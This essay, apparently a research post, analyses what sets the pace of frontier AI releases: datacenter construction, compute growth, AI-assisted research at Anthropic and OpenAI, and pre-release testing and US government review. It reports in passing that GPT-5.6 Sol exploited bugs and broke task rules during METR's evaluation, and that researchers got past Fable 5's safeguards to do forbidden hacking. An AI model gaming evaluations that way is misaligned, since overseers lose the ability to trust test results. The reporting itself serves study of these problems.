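Epoch AI used estimates like these in 2025 to argue that the growth of AI compute would soon slow. The next table shows that companies have to take on slower projects as they invest more.

| What the company needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 years |
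| A new datacenter | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large datacenter and its power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

From the first row to the last, investment rises 10,000-fold and the lead time rises by four to five years, so Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in investment adds about a year. These delays add up if investors pay for one step at a time. In 2025 OpenAI probably had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing by a factor of about 2.2 a year. At that rate a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but after adjusting for lead times, Epoch AI expects it around 2035.

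The essay raises several objections to this argument besides the possibility of better forecasts of returns. Companies can shorten lead times, as xAI did with the first Colossus, or apply for permits before they have the money. A government could pay for a crash program, and robots might eventually speed up construction. Epoch AI still expects a slowdown but is unsure of its size. It says each tenfold increase might add four months instead of eight, although the essay's main estimate is about a year.

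The estimated lead times for very large sites have been fairly accurate. New Carlisle and Abilene both took between two and three years to reach 1 GW, and Colossus 2 was faster. Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana may also be finished earlier than first estimated. The 2025 essay gave a completion date of late 2029 or 2030, whereas Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* projects completion in 2028.

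The predicted slowdown had not appeared by 2026, at least in the size of the largest site. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at one site grew by a factor of 3.3 a year from August 2024 to May 2026, doubling every seven months. Financing has not been an obvious obstacle either. An August 2026 case study of Anthropic, listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. A June analysis listed there found that the capital spending of five large technology companies was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, so they may come to depend more on investors.

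This is only an early test, because the forecast is about a company's total compute and the predicted delay grows with scale. Growth in the record for IT power might slow sooner. The record has grown by a factor of 2.3 a year since mid-2024, but the three record-setting sites that Epoch AI expects in 2028 have only about half the power that this trend implies. Epoch AI does not consider this strong evidence of a slowdown, because there are only six past records.

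The table also understates how much compute a company can rent. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay xAI $1.25 billion a month for capacity at the two Colossus sites, which xAI had already built, and could start using it within weeks. Renting on this scale lets one company get a large amount of compute without waiting for its own site, though it doesn't speed up construction across the industry.

### What slower compute growth could do to capabilities

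*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much a compute slowdown would affect AI capability. It measures capability by METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. The time horizon at a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

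In their model, the horizon depends on training compute and the quality of algorithms, and better algorithms come from experiments that also need compute. If a company divides its research compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions, slower growth in the total slows both sources of progress. Since the horizon and research compute both grew at steady exponential rates in the past, the model implies that their growth rates are proportional:

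growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of research compute

Here c is a constant estimated from OpenAI's 2018 to 2025 record. If compute growth halves, the horizon's growth rate also halves, so each doubling of the horizon takes twice as long.

They then applied this to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute grows at about the old rate until 2028 and more slowly afterward. The model predicts that AI will complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, instead of 2029 if the old trend continues. At an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years, because AI reaches that level later and more of the remaining progress happens after compute growth has slowed.

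As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in both, although the gains leveled off somewhat for the largest models. They don't consider this comparison decisive, and it tests only the effect of training compute. The more questionable assumption is that compute, and not the number or skill of researchers, limits algorithmic progress. That assumption rules out the possibility that AI researchers speed up progress without more chips. METR found that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's 2026 acceleration, which is some evidence against a fixed link between the growth rates of compute and algorithmic progress.

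Even if the model is right, slower progress might not lengthen the interval between releases. Suppose a company releases a model every seven months, each with twice the time horizon of the last. If the time horizon started growing half as fast, the company could wait 14 months for the next doubling, or keep releasing every seven months, with each model's horizon about 40% longer than the last.

### Why long builds need not mean long intervals

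Overlapping sites and phased openings gave Anthropic six large additions of compute in 16 months, or about one every three months, although New Carlisle alone took more than two years to reach 1 GW. Parts of New Carlisle opened in June 2025, December 2025, March 2026 and October 2026. Anthropic also got all of the first Colossus in May 2026 and began using part of Colossus 2 in June.

Having several sites also protects a company from delays at any one of them. Abilene stayed at about 206 MW of IT power from December 2025 until at least late May 2026, yet OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster in early 2026. OpenAI probably also had access to Fairwater Atlanta, which had opened in October 2025. The delay at Abilene may have held back a larger model, but it did not stop OpenAI's base models from improving.

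A single site can also train many models. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Fairwater Atlanta could do 23 GPT-4-sized training runs each month. At that rate, a run the size of Grok 3's, which was 17 times larger than GPT-4's, would take about three weeks. Fairwater Atlanta has since roughly doubled its capacity. Anthropic's Kaplan has said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, an amount the site could have supplied in about a week even before it expanded.

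These calculations assume that one developer uses the whole site for one run, but developers also need compute for customers and research. Epoch AI has estimated that most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments, not to the final training runs of models it released. Such a company can enlarge its next training run without a new building by shifting compute away from experiments. This may slow its research, particularly if Whitfill and colleagues are right that experiments drive algorithmic progress.

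Companies can also connect sites. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a direct network that lets its two Fairwater datacenters work together on training. Epoch AI noted in June 2026 that clusters spread over several campuses were still uncommon and that developers had demonstrated them only below frontier scale. If such clusters become practical for the largest models, the size of any one site will matter less.

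Construction probably limits the size of the largest possible training run and how much compute is left for everything else. It would set the interval between base models only if a company insisted on a much larger run each time. At the recent growth rate of 3.3 times a year, a company would wait about 23 months for ten times as much compute at one site, but only seven months for twice as much.

### A pause in record-sized datacenters

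In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that no datacenter would have meaningfully more computing capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Epoch measures capacity in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total peak speed. The projected pause in the growth of the largest site should help show how much construction affects the interval between model generations.

Colossus 2 has kept growing since then. The next table combines the June projections with later figures for Colossus 2 from its site record and Epoch AI's database. The last column extends the past growth rate of 3.3 times a year.

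| Date | Largest site | Capacity (millions of H100 equivalents) | Past trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jun 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Early Dec 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Feb 2027 | Colossus 2 (projected) | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Oct 2027 | Google's Goodnight, Texas (projected) | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| Nov 2027 | QTS Cedar Rapids, Iowa (projected) | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| Jan 2028 | Meta's Hyperion (projected) | 3.7 | 5.3 |

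With the expansion of Colossus 2, the record should stay close to its trend until about February 2027, then hardly grow until the autumn. The flat period is likely to last about eight months, not the year or more that the June projection suggested. It could last longer because the recovery in November depends on Cedar Rapids. Epoch AI's September analysis does not include that site among those projected to set power records, although it might still set a computing record with more efficient chips.

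If the size of a single site limits the largest training runs, those runs should grow little during 2027, and larger base models should follow the new sites in 2028. OpenAI may provide a clearer test than the industry as a whole. It gave up its planned expansion at Abilene, which Microsoft then took over. In Epoch AI's June data, OpenAI's next site larger than Abilene is expected in the United Arab Emirates in January 2028. If OpenAI's base models keep improving quickly throughout 2027, the size of its largest site probably doesn't determine the interval between them.

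Slower improvement would be harder to interpret. Colossus 2 has several users, so a single developer may not have access to all of it. Epoch AI's database also covers only an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, and even recent entries can change a lot. In June, for example, Epoch AI put Prometheus at 680,000 H100 equivalents as of mid-May, but it later cut that estimate to 419,000. Companies might also train less by choice, as Anthropic did when it postponed its next pretraining run.

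## Company data on algorithms, reinforcement learning and AI-assisted research

Companies keep their training methods secret, so most improvements in them leave no public record, unlike chips and buildings. In late 2026 outsiders got a partial view from METR's study of Anthropic, OpenAI's loss record and Anthropic's statements about its training compute. This evidence helps show whether better methods, and AI that helps find them, explain the faster progress of 2026. Whether faster progress also shortens the interval between releases is a separate question.

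### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's staff worked with Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to METR's summary, quoted by thezvi, they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal surveys, and data on training compute, headcount, code output, spending on AI agents, and algorithmic efficiency in pretraining and reinforcement learning. They also held about 15 interviews with key staff, which excluded particularly sensitive topics. Anthropic declined to share relevant information in a few cases.

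METR found that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic made about as much benchmark progress in that year as in the previous two, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR's overall judgment, based partly on evidence it could not publish, is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

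The result depends partly on unreleased models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic had earlier reported a 1.7-fold acceleration, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that customers don't have. thezvi notes that, using public models alone, one could argue that scores jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise rose at the old rate. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast also fits well.

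*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, suggests that Anthropic may have trained the model with more compute than its usual trend would predict. If so, later progress could slow, because a jump that came from one unusually large model might not be repeated. METR saw Anthropic's compute figures and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Compute could still have grown at its usual rate and contributed as much to progress as before.

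METR's best guess is that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though Infobae reports that METR considers this number very uncertain. By this estimate, if the rate of progress has doubled, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, so AI's share has probably grown since then.

The researchers on the project had thought a marked acceleration was unlikely, because research tends to bring diminishing returns and depends on compute, so some other input would have had to grow remarkably fast. According to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's text, most but not all of them accepted after seeing the internal data that progress had roughly doubled. Much of the secret evidence can plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and Anthropic's own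 researchers are also unsure how to combine it.

The estimate could be too high because AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It could be too low because some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, and because AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world impact.

Anthropic's redactions make these possibilities hard to check. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing exactly what drives the speedup would be commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much. Anthropic was about to go public, which might have given it a reason to exaggerate its progress. But METR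 found that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

### How much AI speeds up research

The evidence that AI caused most of the acceleration is weaker than the evidence that progress accelerated. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. That was twice their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. METR gave these answers little weight because employees had put little effort into them, and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

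Both numbers could still be roughly right. Suppose researchers spend half of a project's time working and the other half waiting for experiments to run on chips. If AI makes their work 12 times as fast but doesn't shorten the wait, the project goes only 1.85 times as fast. Even if their work took no time, the project would go only twice as fast.

Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) argues that this implies coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's effective output. In a common type of economic model, if coding counts for a third of research and the amount of other work stays the same, eight times as much code doubles the output, because the cube root of 8 is 2. Kwa assumes that a line of code is as useful and concise as before 2025. If AI writes longer code for the same job, the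 true gain is smaller. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

AI has done much worse when it had to find better training methods by itself. In July METR tested this with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR gave each of six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on a highly optimized version. GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR estimated that human contributors needed about $2,500 for each 1%, so $10,000 of human work would yield about 4%. This estimate is rough because it rests on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's guesses about the effort.

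This result is compatible with a large speedup at Anthropic, where AI mainly assists human researchers. A researcher who knows which idea to try can save a lot of time by having AI write and debug the experiment. Anthropic also has better models than those METR tested. But the result makes it less likely that AI had already taken over discovering new training methods by mid-2026.

The timing also limits how much of the acceleration AI can explain. METR (2026) points out that faster capability growth lags behind AI's contribution, because it appears only once a model with the improvements exists. dprkay likewise expects a fairly long delay between a model becoming available and its effect on later models. Anthropic's acceleration began in October 2025, but Mythos was not ready until about February 2026, so Mythos cannot have caused the first few months of it.

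### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI says its pretraining loss began falling seven times faster mostly because of long-term research and compute, with automation playing a smaller part. It also says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. Cotra and Denain, who measured the speedup, left OpenAI's newest internal model out of their calculation.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
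| What improved faster | Benchmark scores | Pretraining loss |
| Start of the acceleration | October 2025 | February 2026 |
| Size | 1.9 times | 7.1 times |
| Main suggested cause | AI assistance | Long-term research and compute |
| Who suggested it | METR, after seeing internal data | OpenAI |

METR's guess for Anthropic is nearly the opposite of OpenAI's explanation, but the two refer to different measures. OpenAI's loss record bends sharply in 2026, while capability indices do not. METR researchers proposed a reason in December, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, which loss does not measure. An older model could have made up for a mediocre base model by reasoning at length, and so scored better on benchmarks than its loss suggested. METR presents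 this as a hypothesis and gave it less review than its full reports.

OpenAI's history could explain much of the remaining difference. Drawing on a description by OpenAI president Greg Brockman, gw writes that the Spud base model incorporated two years of research. gw suggests that OpenAI then also applied compute it had previously been unable to use well. This explanation agrees with OpenAI's own attribution, and gw criticizes Cotra and Denain for not treating it as the default.

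The sevenfold figure is also large partly because improvement was so slow in the comparison period. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's loss fell by an average of about 0.049 a year, and the rate since February is about three times that.

Anthropic had no stall of that length. From April to November 2026, its loss fell about twice as fast as it had on average over the previous three years if unreleased models are included, and at nearly the same rate if they are excluded. This is much closer to METR's doubling than to OpenAI's sevenfold change.

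The accounts also agree that AI's contribution is recent. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to human research. METR thinks causes other than AI mattered in late 2025, and OpenAI mentions AI's design contributions only for its latest models. Human research and compute may therefore have started the acceleration at Anthropic and OpenAI, with AI contributing more later.

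OpenAI names investment in compute as a main cause, while METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause at Anthropic. Both could be right if OpenAI resumed scaling up after a pause while Anthropic grew steadily, but OpenAI gives no numbers. Dividing the credit among people, AI and compute is also partly arbitrary, because a single result may need a person to think of the experiment, AI to write the code and a new cluster to run it.

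### How much compute the 2026 Claude models used

Kaplan disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that many took considerably fewer. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, McCandlish said that some of these models advanced the frontier and that outsiders generally overestimate Anthropic's training compute. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that the 10²⁶ figure covers post-training as well as pretraining.

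At the speed of Grok 3's training run, 10²⁶ operations would take about 26 days. Most Claude models thus needed less than a third of the compute xAI used for Grok 3 a year earlier. This suggests that Anthropic's recent progress came more from better methods than from larger training runs.

The disclosure is less informative about the largest models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, notes that "most" is consistent with the Mythos and Fable models using more than 10²⁶ operations, and probably Opus 5.5 as well. A count of all releases includes many small and mid-sized models, but the largest ones are the most likely to be delayed until chips are available.

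McCandlish credits algorithms with much of the recent improvement. He also expects that AI-assisted research could make capabilities grow faster even if training runs do not get much bigger. Zvi quotes a personal comment by a METR employee, who writes as Tenobrus and considers compute efficiency a very large part of the acceleration. If a new method halves the compute needed for a given model, a company can finish a four-month run in two months, or train for the full four months and get a better model.

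### Several releases from one base model

Reinforcement learning lets a company release a better model without repeating pretraining. It starts with the existing base model and a large set of tasks that software can score, such as programming problems with tests. The model attempts each task many times. The training software then adjusts the model's weights to make the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely, and the process repeats with the updated model.

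A better base model makes reinforcement learning more productive because it starts with some success on harder problems. If the base model solves a problem once in 20 attempts, a batch of 64 attempts will contain about three correct ones, which training can reinforce. If it succeeds only once in 10,000 attempts, fewer than one batch in 150 will contain a correct answer, and the model will learn almost nothing from training on that problem.

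OpenAI describes the later stages as drawing out abilities that the base model already has. GPT-4 could already benefit from writing out its reasoning, so OpenAI trained for that skill and built its reasoning models.

A company can save a model's weights as a checkpoint at any point during reinforcement learning. It can test and sell one checkpoint while training continues on another copy. It can also restart reinforcement learning from the original base model with new tasks or a better training algorithm.

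METR's chart may include unreleased models that are not separate generations in the sense of new base models. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 share dates with public Claude models and score 1.6 to 1.7 AECI points above them, which is about three weeks of progress at the recent rate of about 29 points a year. dprkay takes the matching dates and close scores to mean that the two models in each pair are checkpoints with the same base model.

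It is hard to tell how much reinforcement learning alone contributed to faster capability growth. Epoch AI notes that within the same few months of 2024, companies began to use more reinforcement learning, let models write out their reasoning, and spend more compute on each answer. These changes also amplify each other, since training teaches the model to make good use of a longer answer.

### Shorter intervals or bigger steps

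If capabilities grow twice as fast, a company can release improvements of the same size twice as often, or improvements twice as large at the same interval. Anthropic seems to have mostly shortened the interval between releases. The table uses the release dates and AECI scores from the company's loss record.

| Models | Average interval | Average gain (AECI points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet, 2024–25 | 125 days | about 5 |
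| Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, 2026 | 66–80 days | 4.75 |
| Three unreleased models, Aug–Nov 2026 | 1–2 months | 5.25 |

The gain per model stayed at about five points while the interval fell by more than a third. Perhaps Anthropic releases a new model once the improvement is large enough for customers to notice. With only two intervals in each row, the similar gains could also be a coincidence. The rows also compare models of different sizes, as the Sonnet models were mid-sized and the Fable models were among Anthropic's largest.

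By Sullivan's count, OpenAI's flagships came 51 days apart during 2026, up slightly from 46, even though its base models were improving much faster than before. OpenAI therefore seems to have used the faster progress mainly to make larger improvements in its base models. The difference between the two companies suggests that the release interval depends on both the speed of research, which determines how much better the next model can be by a given date, and the company's choice of when to release it.

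The more each model helps to build the next, the more a recurring delay such as Anthropic's 14-day wait can lengthen every interval. The interval could still be shorter overall if AI saves researchers months of work.

A shortage of compute can also slow research, even when the final training runs are small. In the earlier example, people's work and experiments each took half of a project. After AI makes the human work 12 times as fast, experiments take up 92% of the remaining time. Doubling the speed of the experiments with extra chips would then raise the total speedup from 1.85 to about 3.4. Before AI assistance, the same chips would have made the project only a third faster. More AI assistance could therefore make the supply of chips more important for the interval between model generations.

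OpenAI acknowledges that deep learning research depends more on experiments than mathematics does, so AI's sudden success in mathematics may not carry over fully to it. METR found no significant bottleneck at Anthropic, including in compute for experiments, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they allocate compute and how much of their AI research AI performs. If experiments are becoming the main limit on research, their share of compute should rise as AI does more of the work, unless better methods let each experiment use less compute.

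## Time taken by testing and government review before release

After training a model, a company still has to test it, and since June 2026 US companies have also had to take government review into account. In 2025, outside testers had between a few days and about four weeks to test OpenAI's models. That is short compared with the time between base models, but leading companies now often release named models less than two months apart, so a month of testing could take up half of that interval.

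### GPT-4's seven months

GPT-4 has the best-documented long gap between training and release. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the document on tests and risks that accompanied the model, says training ended in August 2022. OpenAI released the model 195 to 225 days later, on March 14, 2023. The company wrote that it had spent six months on "safety research, risk assessment, and iteration" before the launch. The *GPT-4* page on the tracking site LifeArchitect quotes the same passage with "eight months", perhaps because August to March covers eight calendar months.

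Much of this was safety work. In August OpenAI began recruiting outside experts, eventually more than 50, to look for dangerous or unwanted behavior in GPT-4, a practice called red teaming. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether the model could copy itself to new servers and acquire money, and found that it could not do so effectively. The center did not have access to the final version, which was better at solving problems. OpenAI was still changing the model while the testers worked, so testing was not the only reason for the wait.

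Ryan Lowe, who co-led OpenAI's alignment team, said the company spent about six months after pretraining making GPT-4 both safer and easier to use (Kahn, 2023, *OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe for producing magic’*). Training on reviewers' rankings of its answers taught GPT-4 to refuse dangerous requests and follow ordinary instructions better. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4* (2023), the model was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to answer requests for forbidden content and 40% more likely to give factual answers. Some of the feedback came from users of ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched only at the end of November 2022.

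It is therefore impossible to say how many of the seven months were due to safety concerns. OpenAI would have needed to post-train the model even without them. Microsoft put a version of GPT-4 into its Bing chatbot in February 2023, and the chatbot's erratic behavior suggests that the model was not quite ready even then. But OpenAI said it took six months partly because it feared setting off a race between developers. Forecasters it hired predicted that waiting another six months would reduce this risk, but OpenAI did not wait that long.

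Even if safety work accounted for the whole gap, it did not necessarily lengthen the time between OpenAI's base models, because the chips that trained GPT-4 were free for other work from August 2022. The delay in releasing GPT-4 lengthened the interval before it but shortened the one after it. GPT-4o, which almost certainly had a new base model, came out 14 months after GPT-4. If OpenAI had released GPT-4 as soon as training ended, and GPT-4o on the same date, the interval would have been about 21 months.

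### Testing windows in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing time from months to days (Semafor, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, 2025). The newspaper's eight sources were staff and outside testers (Jikguard, *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months*, 2025). Some had less than a week for testing, and one current tester called the approach "reckless" (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*). When asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities.

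City AM compares those few days with six months for GPT-4, but the six months included repeated retraining, while the few days were the time testers had to run their evaluations. The testers said they would normally have had several months, so testing time probably did fall, though by less than this comparison suggests.

METR's reports give firmer numbers for two models. METR received an early version of GPT-4.5 a week before its release in February 2025, which fits the newspaper's account. It had access to GPT-5, released that August, for four weeks, so testing time had grown again, at least for METR.

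| Model | Release | Tester | Time before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | Outside experts | About 7 months, on changing versions |
| GPT-4.5 | Feb 2025 | METR | 1 week, on an early version |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | METR | 4 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Nov 2025 | METR | Unknown |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Jul 2026 | OpenAI | "Multiple weeks" |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Jul 2026 | METR | Unknown |
| GPT-6 Astra | Sep 2026 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Unknown |

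Sources on the later models are less precise about how long testing took. METR (2026) lists what OpenAI provided for its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, including the final model, a version without safeguards and the model's raw reasoning, but does not give a number of days. OpenAI said it spent multiple weeks looking for weaknesses in Sol, according to Telegraph India's *Sol searching*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes sections on outside tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI. These are all OpenAI models, so they may not represent the industry.

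The time needed for testing depends on the kind of test. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one A100 chip for an automated search for prompts that would defeat Sol's safeguards. A company with 10,000 of these chips could run the search in about three days. Even at the chips' full rated speed, it would use less than 1% of the compute in a training run of 10²⁶ operations, so tests of this kind take little compute away from training.

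Work by human evaluators is harder to speed up. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) argues that a short testing period allows basic prompting and red teaming, which can uncover obvious problems. Evaluators need longer to design tests, find errors in them and run them again. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on outside evaluators working inside a company, mentions a review that took six days instead of the planned two.

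Testing can also go faster when a new model differs little from one that evaluators already know. METR based its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max partly on its conclusion that the model was no more than an incremental improvement on GPT-5. But newer models can also make test results harder to interpret. When METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the model exploited bugs and broke the rules of the tasks more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way, so the result depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts. If evaluators need more time to detect cheating in each new model, testing will take longer and the intervals between releases will grow.

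### Safety frameworks as conditions for release

Most leading companies have a written policy, often called a safety framework, that links test results to precautions. In the ideal version, a company decides in advance which capabilities would be dangerous and which safeguards each would require. If tests show that a model has one of these capabilities and the safeguards aren't ready, the company pauses its development or release. Such a pause could last months, but the rule adds no delay when the safeguards are already in place.

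Companies' actual safety frameworks are much looser. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria drawn from established risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, and the median was 18%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and often left unclear who would make the final decision. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let them all relax their standards together. The scores cover only written commitments, so a company could be more careful in practice than its framework requires.

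Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was an early test of a framework that does set conditions. Anthropic's policy groups precautions into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and Opus 4 was its first model to receive ASL-3 protection. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, evaluators had found the model might help novices make biological weapons. Anthropic added software that monitors prompts and answers for dangerous weapons information, and strengthened security against theft of the model.

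Anthropic adopted these safeguards for Opus 4 as a precaution. It had not established that the model needed them, but it could not clearly rule out the risk. Having the safeguards ready may have saved time, because Anthropic could launch before it had finished determining what the model could do. Opus 4 came out 87 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a shorter interval than the two before it, so the new requirement had no obvious effect on the schedule.

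The dispute was about Anthropic's September 2023 commitment to define ASL-4, the next level, by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete reported that the policy in force when Opus 4 launched, updated eight days earlier, did not define ASL-4. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The company later added that its current policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original commitment also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model was approaching the next level, and that these were still missing.

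Anthropic had disclosed the change in a marked-up copy of the policy, but Obsolete is right that the new commitment was weaker. The change matters for the interval because it removed a possible block on training. Anthropic had originally promised to define the thresholds and tests before it trained ASL-3 models, not just before it released them, so a delay in writing the tests could have blocked a training run.

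Developers are known to have delayed few releases for a safeguard that a framework required. Anthropic held back Claude Mythos for several months, but OpenAI has more often limited what customers can do than delayed releases. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to cross OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems largely by itself. OpenAI released it anyway and restricted its most dangerous capabilities to vetted users, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

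*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI as finding in pre-release testing that GPT-6.2 Astra had become easier to trick into harmful answers. OpenAI then adjusted which requests the model refused, but does not say how long this took. Safety concerns led OpenAI to cancel the planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on November 17, 75 days after GPT-6 Astra launched. Canceling a release in between leaves one longer interval instead of two shorter ones, even if work on the later model does not slow.

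### US government review

The US government had no formal role in the timing of releases until 2026. That changed after Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities. The White House's June 2 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which companies could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using classified tests of their hacking abilities.

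The order states that nothing in it authorizes mandatory licensing. It sets a maximum review period of 30 days, so a review could end sooner. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a draft in May had allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, though news reports often described them as the time before public release. Any period in which only those partners have the model adds to the time before public release.

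On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring export licenses before any foreign person could use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, its two newest models. Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. The company could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

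The letter followed reports that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it perform forbidden hacking tasks. Anthropic replied that other public models could already do the same tasks, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary because the government used no formal testing process or agreed threshold.

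On June 26, a second letter let some trusted partners use the models again, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Fable 5 returned to the public on July 1, after 19 days, with additional safeguards. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US organizations. Anthropic agreed to coordinate with the government on future models, so the episode may also affect later releases.

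OpenAI was more cautious with its next launch, spending a month explaining GPT-5.6 to officials, and thought the release might be staggered. Instead, the government limited the first release on June 26 to about 20 companies that it had approved individually, according to Republic World's *OpenAI's New GPT-5.6 Models Are Here*. OpenAI objected to making this a permanent practice, according to Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*, but accepted it as a way to get the models to the public soon. OpenAI released the models to the general public on July 9, according to Stan's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (2026).

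OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, so the restriction delayed general release by 13 days. This delay is unusually easy to measure because the chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly stated the original plan. The month of briefings probably added less delay, since OpenAI was also testing the models for several weeks before the launch.

Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, and makes the case in more detail in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that the steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. After seeing what happened to Anthropic, OpenAI could hardly regard the government's request as optional. On July 8, the news site Axios described the decision as one would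 describe a license, reporting that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light".

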